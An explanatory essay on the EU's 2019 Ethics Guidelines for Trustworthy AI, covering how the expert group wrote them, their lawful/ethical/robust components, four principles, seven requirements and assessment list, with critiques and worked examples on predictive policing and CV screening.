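# The EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (2019)

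## Who wrote the guidelines, and what they mean by trustworthy AI

The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI are a voluntary European document on how organisations should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence. In 2018 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, brought together 52 independent experts as the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the guidelines and presented them on 8 April 2019. The Commission's official page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), offers the text in 23 languages. The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. It derives four ethical principles from fundamental rights and seven requirements from those principles, then provides a list of questions that organisations can use to check their own systems.

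### The expert group and its nine months

In April 2018 the Commission published an AI strategy that called for more investment, preparation for social and economic changes, and a suitable ethical and legal framework. In June it set up the expert group and asked it to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, then policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and member states. Advice on new laws belonged in the second report, which came out in June 2019. Criticism of the guidelines for not being law is therefore partly criticism of the task the Commission set the group.

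The Commission picked the 52 experts from nearly 500 applicants, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). They included philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists, trade unionists, consumer advocates and company representatives. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, gives the fullest account of what followed. She coordinated the group and defends its work, but she is open about the strains.

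The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) record that the Commission announced on 27 June 2018 that one of the members, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, would be chair. He came from business, and a company biography, Huhtamaki's *Pekka Ala-Pietilä*, lists him as president of Nokia from 1999 to 2005. Halenius's *Ethical AI requires ethical data* mentions that he was also leading Finland's AI programme while he chaired the group. When he presented the group's second report in June 2019, his first takeaway was "Empower and protect humans", according to the consultancy Aphaia. The group's earlier draft of the guidelines said that trustworthy AI would be its "north star", because people will enjoy the full benefits of AI only if they can trust it. One member, the labour scientist Sabine Köszegi, wrote that she reminded herself of that sentence when discussions became difficult. She described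 them as "intense, difficult and at times emotional".

The tight timetable made the work harder. The Commission wanted a draft by the end of 2018 and a final version in March 2019, nine months after the group first met. The group was much larger than most of its kind and also had a second report to write. Its members met nine times in person, and some of them criticised the schedule. They had no time to try their assessment list on real cases before publication, so a pilot followed.

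The draft appeared on 18 December 2018, and the consultation, which closed on 1 February 2019, drew more than 500 comments. Commenters disagreed about the tone, which some found too negative about AI and others too optimistic. But many agreed that the draft's slogan of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" was too narrow, since a system made elsewhere can also harm people in Europe, and the group dropped the limitation.

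The group adopted the guidelines by consensus. Its rules of procedure allowed a vote only if consensus failed, and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. The signatures are weak evidence of agreement, because members signed the document as a whole, and its first page carries a warning that not every member agrees with every statement in it. According to Smuha, members argued about the risks of artificial general intelligence (a machine able to learn any intellectual task a human can) until the last hour of the last meeting.

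On the day the guidelines were published, the Commission issued a Communication, a policy paper titled *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In it, the Commission welcomed the group's work, supported the seven requirements and encouraged organisations to apply them. Smuha notes that the Commission has around 700 active expert groups and rarely devotes a Communication to a report by one of them. The Commission's support had an openly commercial side. Fortune (2019) reported that Andrus Ansip, its vice-president for digital matters, called ethical AI "a win-win proposition that can become a competitive advantage for Europe".

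The guidelines are not binding. The Commission stated in the same Communication that they create no new legal obligations, and an expert group has no power to make law. They are meant for "AI practitioners", which the group defines as individuals and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI systems, except those who use them only as consumers. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a practitioner, as is the firm that wrote the software, but the bank's customer is not.

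### Three components, each necessary

The lawful component means that an AI system complies with all applicable laws and regulations. The ethical component means that it adheres to ethical principles and values, which can go beyond what the law requires. The robustness component concerns preventing unintended harm, so the system has to work reliably both technically and in the social setting where people use it.

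The group considers each component "necessary but not sufficient", so a system that fails on one is not trustworthy, however well it does on the other two.

An AI system can be lawful and technically robust and still not be trustworthy under the guidelines. For example, a shopping app could learn from each customer's behaviour when that person is tired or low, and show its offers at those hours. EU consumer law already forbids aggressive selling, but even if the app broke no law, customers consented to the use of their data, and every statement in the app was true, it would still fail the ethical test. It would be robust, since it does exactly what the operator built it to do. But it sells by bypassing people's judgement, which violates respect for human autonomy, one of the four ethical principles, and better engineering would make it more effective at doing so. The group gives three reasons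 for not stopping at legal compliance: laws can lag behind technology, can be out of step with ethical norms, and can be poorly suited to some problems. The first or the third would apply to this app.

A system with good aims can still cause harm. For example, a team might build software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It handles patient data legally, and its warnings are accurate in the hospital where the team developed it. A second hospital runs its blood tests on a different schedule, so the warnings arrive too late, which is a technical failure. In a third hospital, the warnings arrive on time but include so many false alarms that the nurses mute the device. Patients are harmed there by a social failure, even though the software performs within its specification. The draft required only that AI be "technically robust and reliable", so on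 a literal reading the third hospital's system would have passed, whereas the final wording also covers social failures.

How robust an AI system needs to be depends on what can go wrong. The European Commission accepts lighter supervision for a system that might suggest an unsuitable book than for one that might misdiagnose a cancer.

The rule that every component is necessary is less helpful when the components conflict. Suppose a law obliges a telephone company to run a system for tracking peaceful protesters. If the company complies, it fails the ethical component, and if it refuses, it fails the lawful one, so neither choice counts as trustworthy. The group foresaw such tensions and wrote that "society should endeavour to align them". That is reasonable advice for a parliament, but a later passage on trade-offs is more useful to the company's engineer. Under that passage, a system should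 not go ahead in a given form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists for it.

The guidelines offer guidance on the ethical and robust components of trustworthy AI, but not on the lawful one. The group assumed that organisations would obey the law and left others to explain it. Many laws already applied to AI in 2019, including the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data, and some of them overlap with the seven requirements. But an organisation could work through all the guidelines, find no problems, and still be running an illegal system, so it would need a lawyer to check.

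### Why two components became three

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed only two components of trustworthy AI, technical robustness and "ethical purpose". The group defined ethical purpose as compliance with fundamental rights and applicable regulation, together with respect for "core principles and values".

Many commenters objected that this confused law with ethics. At best, they said, it would leave readers unsure which duties were optional. At worst, it looked like ethics washing, the use of voluntary ethics to delay or replace binding law. Member state representatives, who met the group on 22 January 2019, also asked for more guidance on the text's non-binding nature and its relationship to existing regulation, according to the European Commission's blog post *Towards a Trustworthy AI "Made in Europe"* (2019). Eberhard Schnebel,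 a reader of the post, argued that using ethics to ensure compliance turns ethics into a kind of law, and he wanted a clear line between the two.

Members had raised this worry at the first meeting, before the draft was written. They said that ethical and legal structures must work together to protect consumers.

After the consultation, the group set up a small "legal task force" to remove the confusion from the text. The task force split the first component into two, lawful and ethical. It also clarified the status of fundamental rights, which are both enforceable law and moral claims, and restated that the guidelines do not replace present or future regulation.

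Logically, the split changes very little. A system that had to be lawful and ethical under one heading now has to be both under two, so the shopping app fails either way. The draft also stated plainly that following it did not replace legal compliance. But under the final version an organisation has to say which of the two requirements it has failed, and a regulator can act only on the legal one. The label "ethical" is also better than "ethical purpose", which the Commission's own blog post had explained as "good intentions", because an organisation can have good intentions while its system treats people badly.

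### Can AI be trustworthy at all?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and one of the group's 52 members, attacked its central idea in the week the guidelines were published. In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans, not machines, can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He had still signed the guidelines, and in the same piece he described them as a compromise he was not proud of that was "nevertheless the best in the world on the subject".

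The objection draws on a familiar distinction between reliance and trust. People rely on a kettle, but if it breaks it has not let them down in the way a friend can, because it never owed them anything. On this view a machine can only be reliable, and calling it trustworthy credits it with a commitment it cannot have. Metzinger added the practical point that good, robust AI will make an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically.

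Commenters on the draft had also made the conceptual objection, and the group answered it with a new paragraph in the final text. According to that paragraph, trustworthy AI concerns not only the software but also "the trustworthiness of all actors and processes" around the system throughout its life cycle. The group compares AI with aviation, nuclear power and food safety, where trust depends on the whole arrangement and not on single components. The group had already hinted at this in the draft, with a passage on trust in the technology, the rules that govern it and the businesses behind it.

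This answer rebuts the charge that "trustworthy AI" is nonsense. Nobody thinks it is a conceptual error to call an airline trustworthy, although an airline consists largely of metal and procedures. It also involves people who make commitments and can break them, such as pilots, mechanics, managers and outside inspectors. If "trustworthy AI" is shorthand for a similar combination of people and technology, Metzinger's conclusion does not follow, even if his premise is true. His practical point also supports the guidelines, because robust AI in the hands of an unethical government fails the ethical component and so is not trustworthy AI by the group's own definition.

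The shorthand "trustworthy AI" keeps being used in ways that suggest a property of a product. The European Commission's page for the guidelines, for example, lists seven requirements "that AI systems should meet in order to be deemed trustworthy". If trustworthiness belongs to the whole arrangement in which a product is used, selling the product elsewhere doesn't guarantee trustworthiness there. The same face-recognition software might be part of a trustworthy arrangement in one country and an appalling one in another, and a seller who advertises it as trustworthy AI is making a claim about buyers it may never have met. The group's best defence of the term is that it describes the whole arrangement, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's hope for a European brand of trustworthy AI.

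Even when the word is used carefully, another objection remains. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) analysed roughly 100 AI ethics guidelines and found trustworthiness linked to transparency, reliability, safety, fairness, privacy, accountability and more, with no single principle common to them all. She argues that the word has become an umbrella for everything people consider good, which researchers cannot turn into a working concept. Applying it to the whole system adds to the problem, because the institutions then have to be good as well. The group did break the term down into components, requirements and questions, so readers can find out what it covers, though one may wonder what the word "trustworthy" adds to that list.

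Reinhardt also distinguishes being trustworthy from being trusted, which bears on the group's stated purpose. Either can occur without the other. A friendly voice makes people trust a digital assistant more readily, but it is no evidence that they should. Conversely, developers may do everything right and the public may still stay away, because people decide for themselves whether to trust. The "north star" sentence and Ansip's talk of competitive advantage both rely on the assumption that trustworthiness will bring trust, and that trust will bring uptake. Trustworthiness may lead to both, but it doesn't guarantee them.

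She does accept that AI sits inside a web of trust between people and institutions, and quotes the guidelines on this. But she argues that liberal democracies build in checks and balances, which she describes as institutionalised distrust, rather than simply asking citizens to trust those in power. The equivalents for AI would be binding standards and mandatory audits, and she suggests that people may need these more than further trust. The group went some way in this direction, since its accountability requirement covers audits and redress for people whom a system has harmed. However, the guidelines are voluntary, so even the organisations that most need an audit can decline one.

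## Fundamental rights and the four ethical principles

The group based the ethical component of trustworthy AI on fundamental rights, the basic rights protected by the EU Treaties, the EU Charter and international human rights law. Many of these rights can be enforced in court, and as enforceable law they belong to the lawful component. They are also moral entitlements that people have simply because they are human, whether or not a court would enforce them, and in this sense they belong to the ethical component. The draft switched between the two senses. In the final text, the group wrote that its references to fundamental rights mean the moral entitlements.

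Fundamental rights apply more widely in the moral sense than in the legal one. The EU Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, so much private conduct falls outside it. For example, a landlord might rank applicants with software that guesses from their public posts who will complain about repairs. Even if a rejected applicant had no legal claim, she could argue under the guidelines that the landlord had wronged her, and the firm that sold him the software could not use the gap in the law as a defence.

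Smuha explains that the group took moral claims from a legal catalogue because its 52 members needed common ground, and human rights are among the most viable candidates for a morality people can share across cultures. Gasparotti and Hoffmann (2019), in *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a brief for the think tank cep, approve of this approach for a different reason. When people disagree about what a principle means, they can consult constitutional case law, which keeps ethics and law from drifting far apart. This advantage is real but limited, because the group set the legal sense of the rights aside, so a court ruling can inform the moral argument but can't settle it.

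The group picked five families from this body of rights as the most relevant to AI. The first is respect for human dignity. Every person has intrinsic worth, so AI systems should treat people as moral subjects and not merely as objects "to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". The *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) similarly rejects managing people the way we manage objects or data. It came from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the Commission's standing ethics advisers. Freedom of the individual covers private life, expression and assembly. The remaining families are respect for democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality, non-discrimination and solidarity, including the rights of people at risk of exclusion; and citizens' rights, such as the right to vote and to good administration.

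The group then named four principles and tied each to articles of the EU Charter.

| Principle | Charter articles | What the articles protect | Name in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for human autonomy | 1 and 6 | Human dignity; liberty and security | Autonomy |
| Prevention of harm | 3 | Physical and mental integrity | Non-maleficence |
| Fairness | 21 and following | Non-discrimination, solidarity, justice | Justice |
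| Explicability | 47 | Effective remedy and fair trial | Explicability |

These ties are looser than the word "derive" suggests. The High-Level Expert Group on AI described the principles as "closely linked" to the articles, and someone could accept every article and still draw up a different list of principles. Privacy and data protection have their own Charter articles, 7 and 8, yet no principle is based on them. The group treated privacy as part of preventing harm and later gave it a separate requirement. In the draft, the group had worked through one derivation. It argued that because humans have inherent value, they should be free to make choices about their own lives, and that they therefore need enough information to give informed consent. Each step is plausible, but each needs a moral premise that the Charter doesn't supply.

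### From medical ethics to AI

Three of the four principles come from medical ethics. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed that doctors and researchers should respect autonomy, avoid harm (non-maleficence), do good (beneficence) and act justly. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which did not start from that list, set out nine principles in its statement of March 2018: human dignity; autonomy; responsibility; justice, equity and solidarity; democracy; rule of law and accountability; security, safety and bodily and mental integrity; data protection and privacy; and sustainability. A representative of the European Group presented them at the expert group's first meeting.

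The four medical principles entered the guidelines through AI4People, a project that compared several existing sets of AI principles. According to the draft, the project looked at the nine principles above and 36 more. It found that they all fitted under the four medical principles plus a new one, explicability. The expert group adopted all five in the draft, then cut them to four in the final text.

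In *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, Floridi confirms that the guidelines drew on the AI4People framework. He was the first author of that framework and a member of the expert group, so he is not a neutral source. He concedes that the guidelines are not very original, but thinks originality would have been "a bit concerning" after more than half a century of discussion. His better argument is that over 70 ethics frameworks for AI already existed, and a company could choose whichever one justified what it was already doing. A single authoritative list makes that harder, even if everything on it is familiar.

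### What happened to beneficence

The group dropped one of the draft's principles, beneficence. Under the heading "Do Good", the draft had asked developers to design AI systems to improve individual and collective wellbeing. Smuha counts the principle's inclusion among the most controversial points the group discussed, and adds that disagreements often did not follow the lines between stakeholder groups, such as industry and civil society.

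AI4People makes the main argument for keeping beneficence as a principle. People can underuse AI as well as overuse or misuse it, and the benefits they miss count as a loss. A hospital that turns down a reliable screening tool out of excessive caution leaves some cancers undetected. It is hard to say which duty the hospital has breached if its only duties are to avoid harm, be fair, respect autonomy and explain.

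There are also decent reasons for cutting the draft's principle of beneficence. A doctor has a duty to help patients, whereas most firms have customers, and few people think that the maker of a harmless card game acts unethically because the game does no great good. The draft also listed "wealth maximization" among the ways in which AI can improve wellbeing, which would have let a company count its own profits as an ethical benefit.

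The guidelines still reflect the earlier principle of doing good in a few places. Just before the four principles, the group wrote that AI systems should improve individual and collective wellbeing. One of the seven requirements concerns societal and environmental well-being, and the guidelines close with examples of useful applications. But the group calls only the four principles ethical imperatives. Doing good is now an aim of trustworthy AI, so a practitioner who falls short of it has not violated a principle.

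### What the four principles demand

Respect for human autonomy means that people who interact with AI systems keep full and effective self-determination and can take part in democracy. AI systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans". They should strengthen people's abilities, leave them meaningful choices and remain under human oversight. The draft version of the principle also included a right to opt out and a right of withdrawal, but the final version does not.

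Under the autonomy principle, AI systems should not "unjustifiably" interfere with people's choices or deceive them. Some interference is clearly justified, as when a car brakes before its distracted driver hits a cyclist. Deception is harder to judge. Suppose a woman with dementia believes that her late husband is at work, and a companion robot goes along with this because the truth would distress her afresh each day. The autonomy principle could allow this, but under fairness the group wrote, without any qualifier, that the use of AI should never deceive people. The group did not indicate which principle prevails.

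Prevention of harm means that AI systems should neither cause harm nor make it worse. It covers dignity, mental and physical integrity, and collective harms such as damage to a society's political life. Systems must be safe, technically robust and protected against malicious use. The Guidelines ask for particular attention to unequal power or information, such as between employers and employees, businesses and consumers, or governments and citizens. For example, shift-planning software may work flawlessly and still wear staff down by changing their hours at a day's notice, because those who need the job can't refuse. A freelancer who could turn the work down might suffer no harm from the same program.

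The principle of prevention of harm also extends to the natural environment and all living beings. In its draft, the group mentioned the computing power that AI consumes and the minerals in batteries, which often come from uncertified mines. This extension is sensible, but it goes further than the rights the group cited, because Article 3 of the EU Charter protects only the integrity of persons.

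Fairness has a substantive and a procedural dimension. The substantive dimension requires a just distribution of benefits and costs, equal opportunity, and freedom from unfair bias, discrimination and stigmatisation. It also includes proportionality, which means that practitioners should do no more than their aim requires and should choose the means that intrude least on rights. The procedural dimension requires that people be able to contest decisions and obtain redress. For this, the body accountable for the decision must be identifiable and the decision-making process must be explainable.

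A lender can satisfy the substantive dimension of fairness without the procedural one, or the reverse. Its model might treat all groups of applicants evenly while the lender gives people rejected by mistake no way to appeal. Or the lender might handle appeals well but use a model that consistently marks down applicants from one neighbourhood, so that only those with the time to appeal get a fair result. Gasparotti and Hoffmann complain that the group never clarified when a bias is "unfair", and they are right that the substantive dimension depends on that definition. The procedural dimension is easier to check, because an outsider can try to appeal.

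Explicability requires transparent processes, open communication about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that practitioners can explain, as far as possible, to the people affected. The group accepted that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a given output. For such "black box" systems, it allowed other measures instead, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. These measures are traceability (records of the data and steps behind a decision), auditability (whether others can examine the system) and clear communication about the system's capabilities.

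How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of an error would be. The Guidelines contrast shopping recommendations with a system that assesses whether a convicted person should get parole. A customer can ignore a bad recommendation, whereas an error in the parole system may keep someone in prison for another year. The contrast is sound, but it covers only the harm caused by errors. A shopping app that targets people when they are most vulnerable makes no error, so it would need little explanation by this test, and objections to it have to rest on the principle of respect for human autonomy instead.

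### Objections to explicability

Explicability is the newest of the four principles and has the most obvious loophole. In slides for a European Parliament event a few weeks before the guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) listed it among the group's unsolved issues and wrote that the problem had been "rhetorically glossed over" with terms such as "traceability" and "auditability".

The parole case shows what he meant. Suppose a black-box system gives a prisoner a high risk score. Traceability might reveal that his file contains another man's arrest, and an audit might show that the system overrates the risk for younger prisoners. With good communication, he would know how often the system is wrong. These measures are useful to him, but they don't explain why he got this score. If his file is accurate and the system performs well on average, he has no basis for challenging the score.

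The group's condition about fundamental rights partly answers Metzinger's charge. Explicability rests on Article 47, the right to an effective remedy. If a prisoner can't effectively challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it, then a black box that makes or drives the decision fails the condition, even with the substitutes in place. On this reading, the exception for black boxes doesn't apply where the stakes are highest. But the group didn't say this explicitly, and a vendor could read the same paragraph as permission to use one. Metzinger's charge therefore applies more to the wording than to the principle.

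One could also object that explicability is only a means to other ends, not a principle. Fairness already requires an explicable process, and nobody wants an explanation of a shopping recommendation for its own sake. I think the expert group partly conceded this by letting the degree of explicability vary with the stakes.

Even as a means, explanation can be indispensable, and it serves more people than those who want to appeal. A surgeon who receives an unexplained recommendation to operate needs to know whether it is based on a tumour or a smudge on the scan, even though she has no complaint about fairness. Floridi says that ethics may advise against leaving a medical decision entirely to an algorithm, without supervision or explanation, even where the law allows it. Gasparotti and Hoffmann add that users should be able to see and correct the personal information a system relies on, which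 would help even if the system is a black box.

### Predictive policing

The group listed the principles in the order that the underlying rights appear in the EU Charter, and wrote that the order implies no hierarchy. This leaves open what to do when the principles conflict. The group's example of a conflict is predictive policing, in which software uses crime records and other data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, so that police can act first. The practice was already common in the United States. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that most major American cities use some form of data-driven policing, and that Los Angeles still aimed to expand it after giving up PredPol, a well-known product.

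The group presented predictive policing as a conflict between two principles. It may reduce crime, which serves the prevention of harm, but the surveillance it involves restricts liberty and privacy, which the group placed under autonomy. Fairness and explicability are also relevant. Police records show where officers have looked for crime as well as where crime occurs. If the software sends more patrols to a district because of its record, the patrols will record more offences there, and the next forecast will seem to confirm the first. Residents then face an unfair share of the stops and searches. They also have trouble contesting a forecast they can't see, while the police can argue that publishing it would help burglars.

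Ranking the principles would not resolve the conflict. SHERPA (2020), an EU research project, asked the Commission to make protection from harm the primary objective. But preventing harm is a reason both for and against the system, because an innocent teenager whom the police search every month is harmed too. The rule of proportionality is more useful. Under it, a police force must ask whether better street lighting would prevent as many burglaries, and whether the software could work with only the locations of past crimes, without names or phone data. Some versions of the system would fail this test, and nobody would need to weigh liberty against safety to reject them.

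### Weighing benefits and absolute rights

The group's test for whatever remains is that the overall benefits of an AI system should "substantially exceed" the foreseeable individual risks. Suppose the software prevents 300 burglaries a year, and each of the 50,000 people in the patrolled district runs a 1 in 500 risk of a groundless search. If we compare the total benefit with the risk to one person, the software passes easily, as would almost anything used on a large enough population. If we add up the risks as well, we would expect 100 groundless searches against 300 prevented burglaries. Whether the benefit then substantially exceeds the risk depends on how bad a burglary is compared with a groundless search, and the group gave no way to compare them.

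A few sentences later, the group said that certain rights, such as human dignity, and their "correlated principles" are absolute and cannot be weighed against other considerations. Smuha traces the passage to the consultation, where commenters wanted guidance on tensions between principles, and to the group's own wish to make clear that not everything can be traded off.

This can be reconciled with the benefit test if practitioners first rule out any system that violates an absolute right, since no surplus of benefits could justify the violation, and only then weigh benefits against risks. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned this way in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. It held that the state could not treat innocent passengers as mere objects, however many people on the ground it might save.

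It is harder to tell which principles are absolute. The group tied autonomy to dignity, so autonomy looks like a "correlated principle" that nobody may balance, yet it is one of the principles being weighed in the policing example. The best solution is to split the principle according to the two articles behind it. Article 6 protects liberty, which the law routinely limits, while Article 1 protects dignity, which the law may not limit. Patrolling a street more often would then be open to balancing. Giving a named teenager a crime score and treating him accordingly, with no chance to answer it, comes much closer to treating him merely as an object. This reading is faithful to the text, but the practitioner has to supply it, along with a view of what violates dignity. Metzinger made a related complaint in his slides, that the non-negotiable red lines had gone, leaving the statement that there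 can be situations with no acceptable trade-off.

The group called its principles abstract prescriptions and wrote that practitioners can't be expected to find the right solution from them alone. It asked for "reasoned, evidence-based reflection" instead of intuition, and for accountable ways of deliberating about conflicts. The draft contained less on conflicts, and its one practical suggestion was to involve internal and external ethics experts.

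Gasparotti and Hoffmann find the guidelines "too general and vague" to implement directly. They want worked solutions to trade-offs and a requirement that developers tell the public how they resolved them. Floridi answers the criticism that the guidelines are too general by saying that they give everyone a common vocabulary and a benchmark. Both are right, but a hospital doctor who uses the medical principles can also turn to an ethics committee, a professional body and decades of published cases. The engineer on the policing project can rule out clear violations of dignity, drop the more intrusive designs and describe the remaining conflict in terms that others can dispute. The public and its representatives should decide how much liberty to give up for fewer burglaries. The group's call for accountable deliberation suggests the same, but the group does not say who should convene it.

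## The seven requirements and the assessment list

The group turned its four principles into seven requirements that practitioners can check more directly, and it considers all seven equally important. Prevention of harm and fairness each underlie three requirements, while respect for human autonomy and explicability each underlie one. Developers should apply the requirements when they design and build a system, and organisations that deploy AI systems should make sure that the systems they use or offer meet them. The people affected should know about the requirements and be able to ask organisations to uphold them.

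### Human agency and oversight

The first requirement supports respect for human autonomy. Before building a system that could damage fundamental rights, an organisation should assess the risks and ask whether it can reduce them or justify them as necessary in a democratic society. Users should have the knowledge and tools to make their own decisions about the system and, where possible, to challenge it. The group also cites people's right under the General Data Protection Regulation not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

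The group distinguishes three forms of human oversight. Take a bank whose software blocks suspicious card payments:

- Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. An employee could confirm or cancel each block before it takes effect.
- Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor how it runs. Staff would set the software's thresholds, watch how many honest customers it blocks, and adjust it.
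- Human-in-command means that people oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. A manager could decide that the software must never block payments to pharmacies, or switch it off altogether.

A bank can use all three forms of human oversight at once. The group wrote that putting a human in the loop is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", and few shoppers would wait at the till for a bank employee to approve their payment. The definitions describe only what people are able to do, so an employee who has six seconds per payment and approves everything still counts as a human in the loop.

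Other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Testing has to find beforehand the errors that people would otherwise catch as they happen. Suppose the bank's software gets 1 payment in 100 wrong and employees catch nine out of ten errors, so that 1 payment in 1,000 still goes wrong. To get the same result without the employees, the bank has to show that the software itself errs no more than once in 1,000 payments. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it takes about 300 test cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100, and about 3,000 for 1 in 1,000. Stricter governance could mean that a named manager answers for the error rate and has to stop the software when the rate passes a set limit.

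The group gave no such numbers, so practitioners have to decide how much extra testing is enough. The exchange also works only for errors that show up in tests. An employee may notice a new type of fraud that nobody thought to put in the test data.

### Technical robustness and safety

The second requirement supports the principle of prevention of harm. Developers should anticipate risks so that a system behaves as intended even if its surroundings change or other agents, "human and artificial", try to interfere with it.

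Resilience to attack covers the data, the model, and the hardware and software they run on. An attacker could poison the training data with false examples, extract the model's workings, or break into the server. The group suggests "red teams", people who try to break the system, and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses. A fallback plan covers what happens if something still goes wrong. The system might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, such as a simple spending limit in a bank's software, or it might ask a human operator before continuing. Asking an operator works only if someone is on duty and still knows how to do the job.

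Accuracy is the ability to make correct judgements, and a system that can't avoid occasional errors should indicate how likely they are. A single accuracy figure can mislead. If 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, software that never blocks a payment is 99.9% accurate but stops no fraud. In the glossary of the revised assessment list, the choice of measure therefore depends on the task.

A reliable system works properly across a range of inputs and situations. Reproducibility means it behaves the same way when someone repeats a test under the same conditions. The sepsis software that gave late warnings in a second hospital was unreliable, though its behaviour may have been reproducible. Reproducibility matters mainly to the people who check a system, because they can't confirm or correct a fault they can't produce again.

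### Privacy, transparency, fairness and society

The requirement of privacy and data governance also serves the principle of prevention of harm. It covers the information people give a system and what the system infers about them, such as a pregnancy inferred from shopping. Organisations should test and document their data at each step, including for systems they bought. They should also specify who may see personal data and when.

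Transparency supports the principle of explicability and requires the same records and explanations. An explanation should be in terms the person affected can follow, and it should cover both the decision and the organisation's reasons for using the system. People should also know when they are dealing with a machine and, where fundamental rights require it, be able to choose a human instead. The group accepted that making a system easier to explain may make it less accurate.

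The requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness serves the principle of fairness. Under it, organisations should remove discriminatory bias during data collection where possible, make systems usable for people with disabilities, and consult the people affected, even after deployment.

The requirement of societal and environmental well-being serves the principles of fairness and prevention of harm. It covers issues ranging from the energy used in training to AI's effects on elections and relationships. It is the hardest of the seven for a single firm to check, because a firm can measure its electricity use but can hardly measure how much it contributes to the decline of public debate.

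### Accountability and trade-offs

Accountability, which the group linked to fairness, supports the other six requirements. Internal and external auditors should be able to evaluate a system, although its owner need not publish its business model. Systems that affect fundamental rights should be open to independent audits. Whistle-blowers, trade unions and others who report legitimate concerns need protection, and people harmed by a system need a way to get redress.

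This requirement also sets out how to handle trade-offs. An organisation identifies the interests and values involved, openly acknowledges any conflict between them, and evaluates each option by its risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights. If it finds no ethically acceptable trade-off, the development, deployment and use of the system should not proceed "in that form", which leaves room for a redesigned system with the same purpose. Otherwise, the organisation chooses an option, documents its reasons and keeps reviewing the choice, and the decision-maker remains accountable for it.

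The *Accountability* chapter of the revised 2020 list repeats much of this passage but omits the sentence about not proceeding. That sentence is still in the guidelines, but a team that reads only the list will miss the one step in the procedure that can stop a project.

### An invented example: screening CVs

The third chapter of the guidelines contains the assessment list, a set of questions on each requirement. In an invented example, an employer uses a tool to screen CVs from 600 men and 400 women. The tool selects 180 men (30%) and 72 women (18%) for interview, so the selection rate for women is 60% of the rate for men.

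Under the fairness requirement, the employer has to say whether it has a working definition of fairness, whether that definition is commonly used, whether it considered others, and whether it measures and tests the one it chose. These are good questions because whether the tool passes depends on the definition. If fairness means equal selection rates, the tool fails, because it selected 72 women and would have selected 120 at the men's rate.

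But the employer might define fairness as equal chances for equally qualified applicants. Suppose 300 of the men and 120 of the women are qualified, and the tool selects 60% of each qualified group and nobody else. It passes this second measure. However, if earlier recruiters judged who was qualified and marked people down for career breaks, the measure will hide that bias.

Under either definition, the employer can answer yes to every question and carry on, because the list sets no pass mark. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records the same criticism of the revised list, which has no assessment criterion and leaves businesses to assess themselves. American agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, generally treating a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's as evidence of adverse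 impact. To reach 80%, the tool would have had to select 96 women.

One reason not to copy the American rule is that under EU law an employer can sometimes justify a gap by showing that the criterion behind it is necessary for the job. Another is that a fixed number easily becomes a target. Still, the group could have set a level at which an employer has to explain the gap, without treating every gap as discrimination.

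The oversight questions have a similar weakness. The employer might report a human in the loop because a recruiter makes the final choice. But if the recruiter reads only the 252 selected CVs, nobody looks at the 748 rejected ones, which include those of any women the tool wrongly excluded. The recruiter may also adopt the tool's preferences. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), on gender bias in algorithm-assisted recruiting, cites *No Thoughts Just AI* for the claim that biased hiring recommendations from language models alter people's decisions and limit their autonomy.

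The trade-off procedure would help this employer more. Suppose that ignoring career breaks raises the women's rate to 27% but makes the tool worse at predicting who will stay for a year. The employer has to name both interests, equal treatment and lower staff turnover, weigh the risk to applicants' rights, and write down its reasons for the decision. It also has to record applicants' sex to measure the gap, which reduces their privacy somewhat. If no version of the ranking is acceptable, the employer can't use the tool to rank applicants, but it could still use it to check that every applicant for a driving job has a licence.

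### The pilot and the 2020 revision

The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Participants could fill in an online survey, share good practice on the European AI Alliance (the Commission's online forum), or volunteer for in-depth interviews. DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* reports fifty interviews and separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical participants. A few days before the pilot closed, more than 450 stakeholders had registered, according to *Is your AI trustworthy?*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* puts the number who took part at more than 350, so some of those who registered probably never sent feedback.

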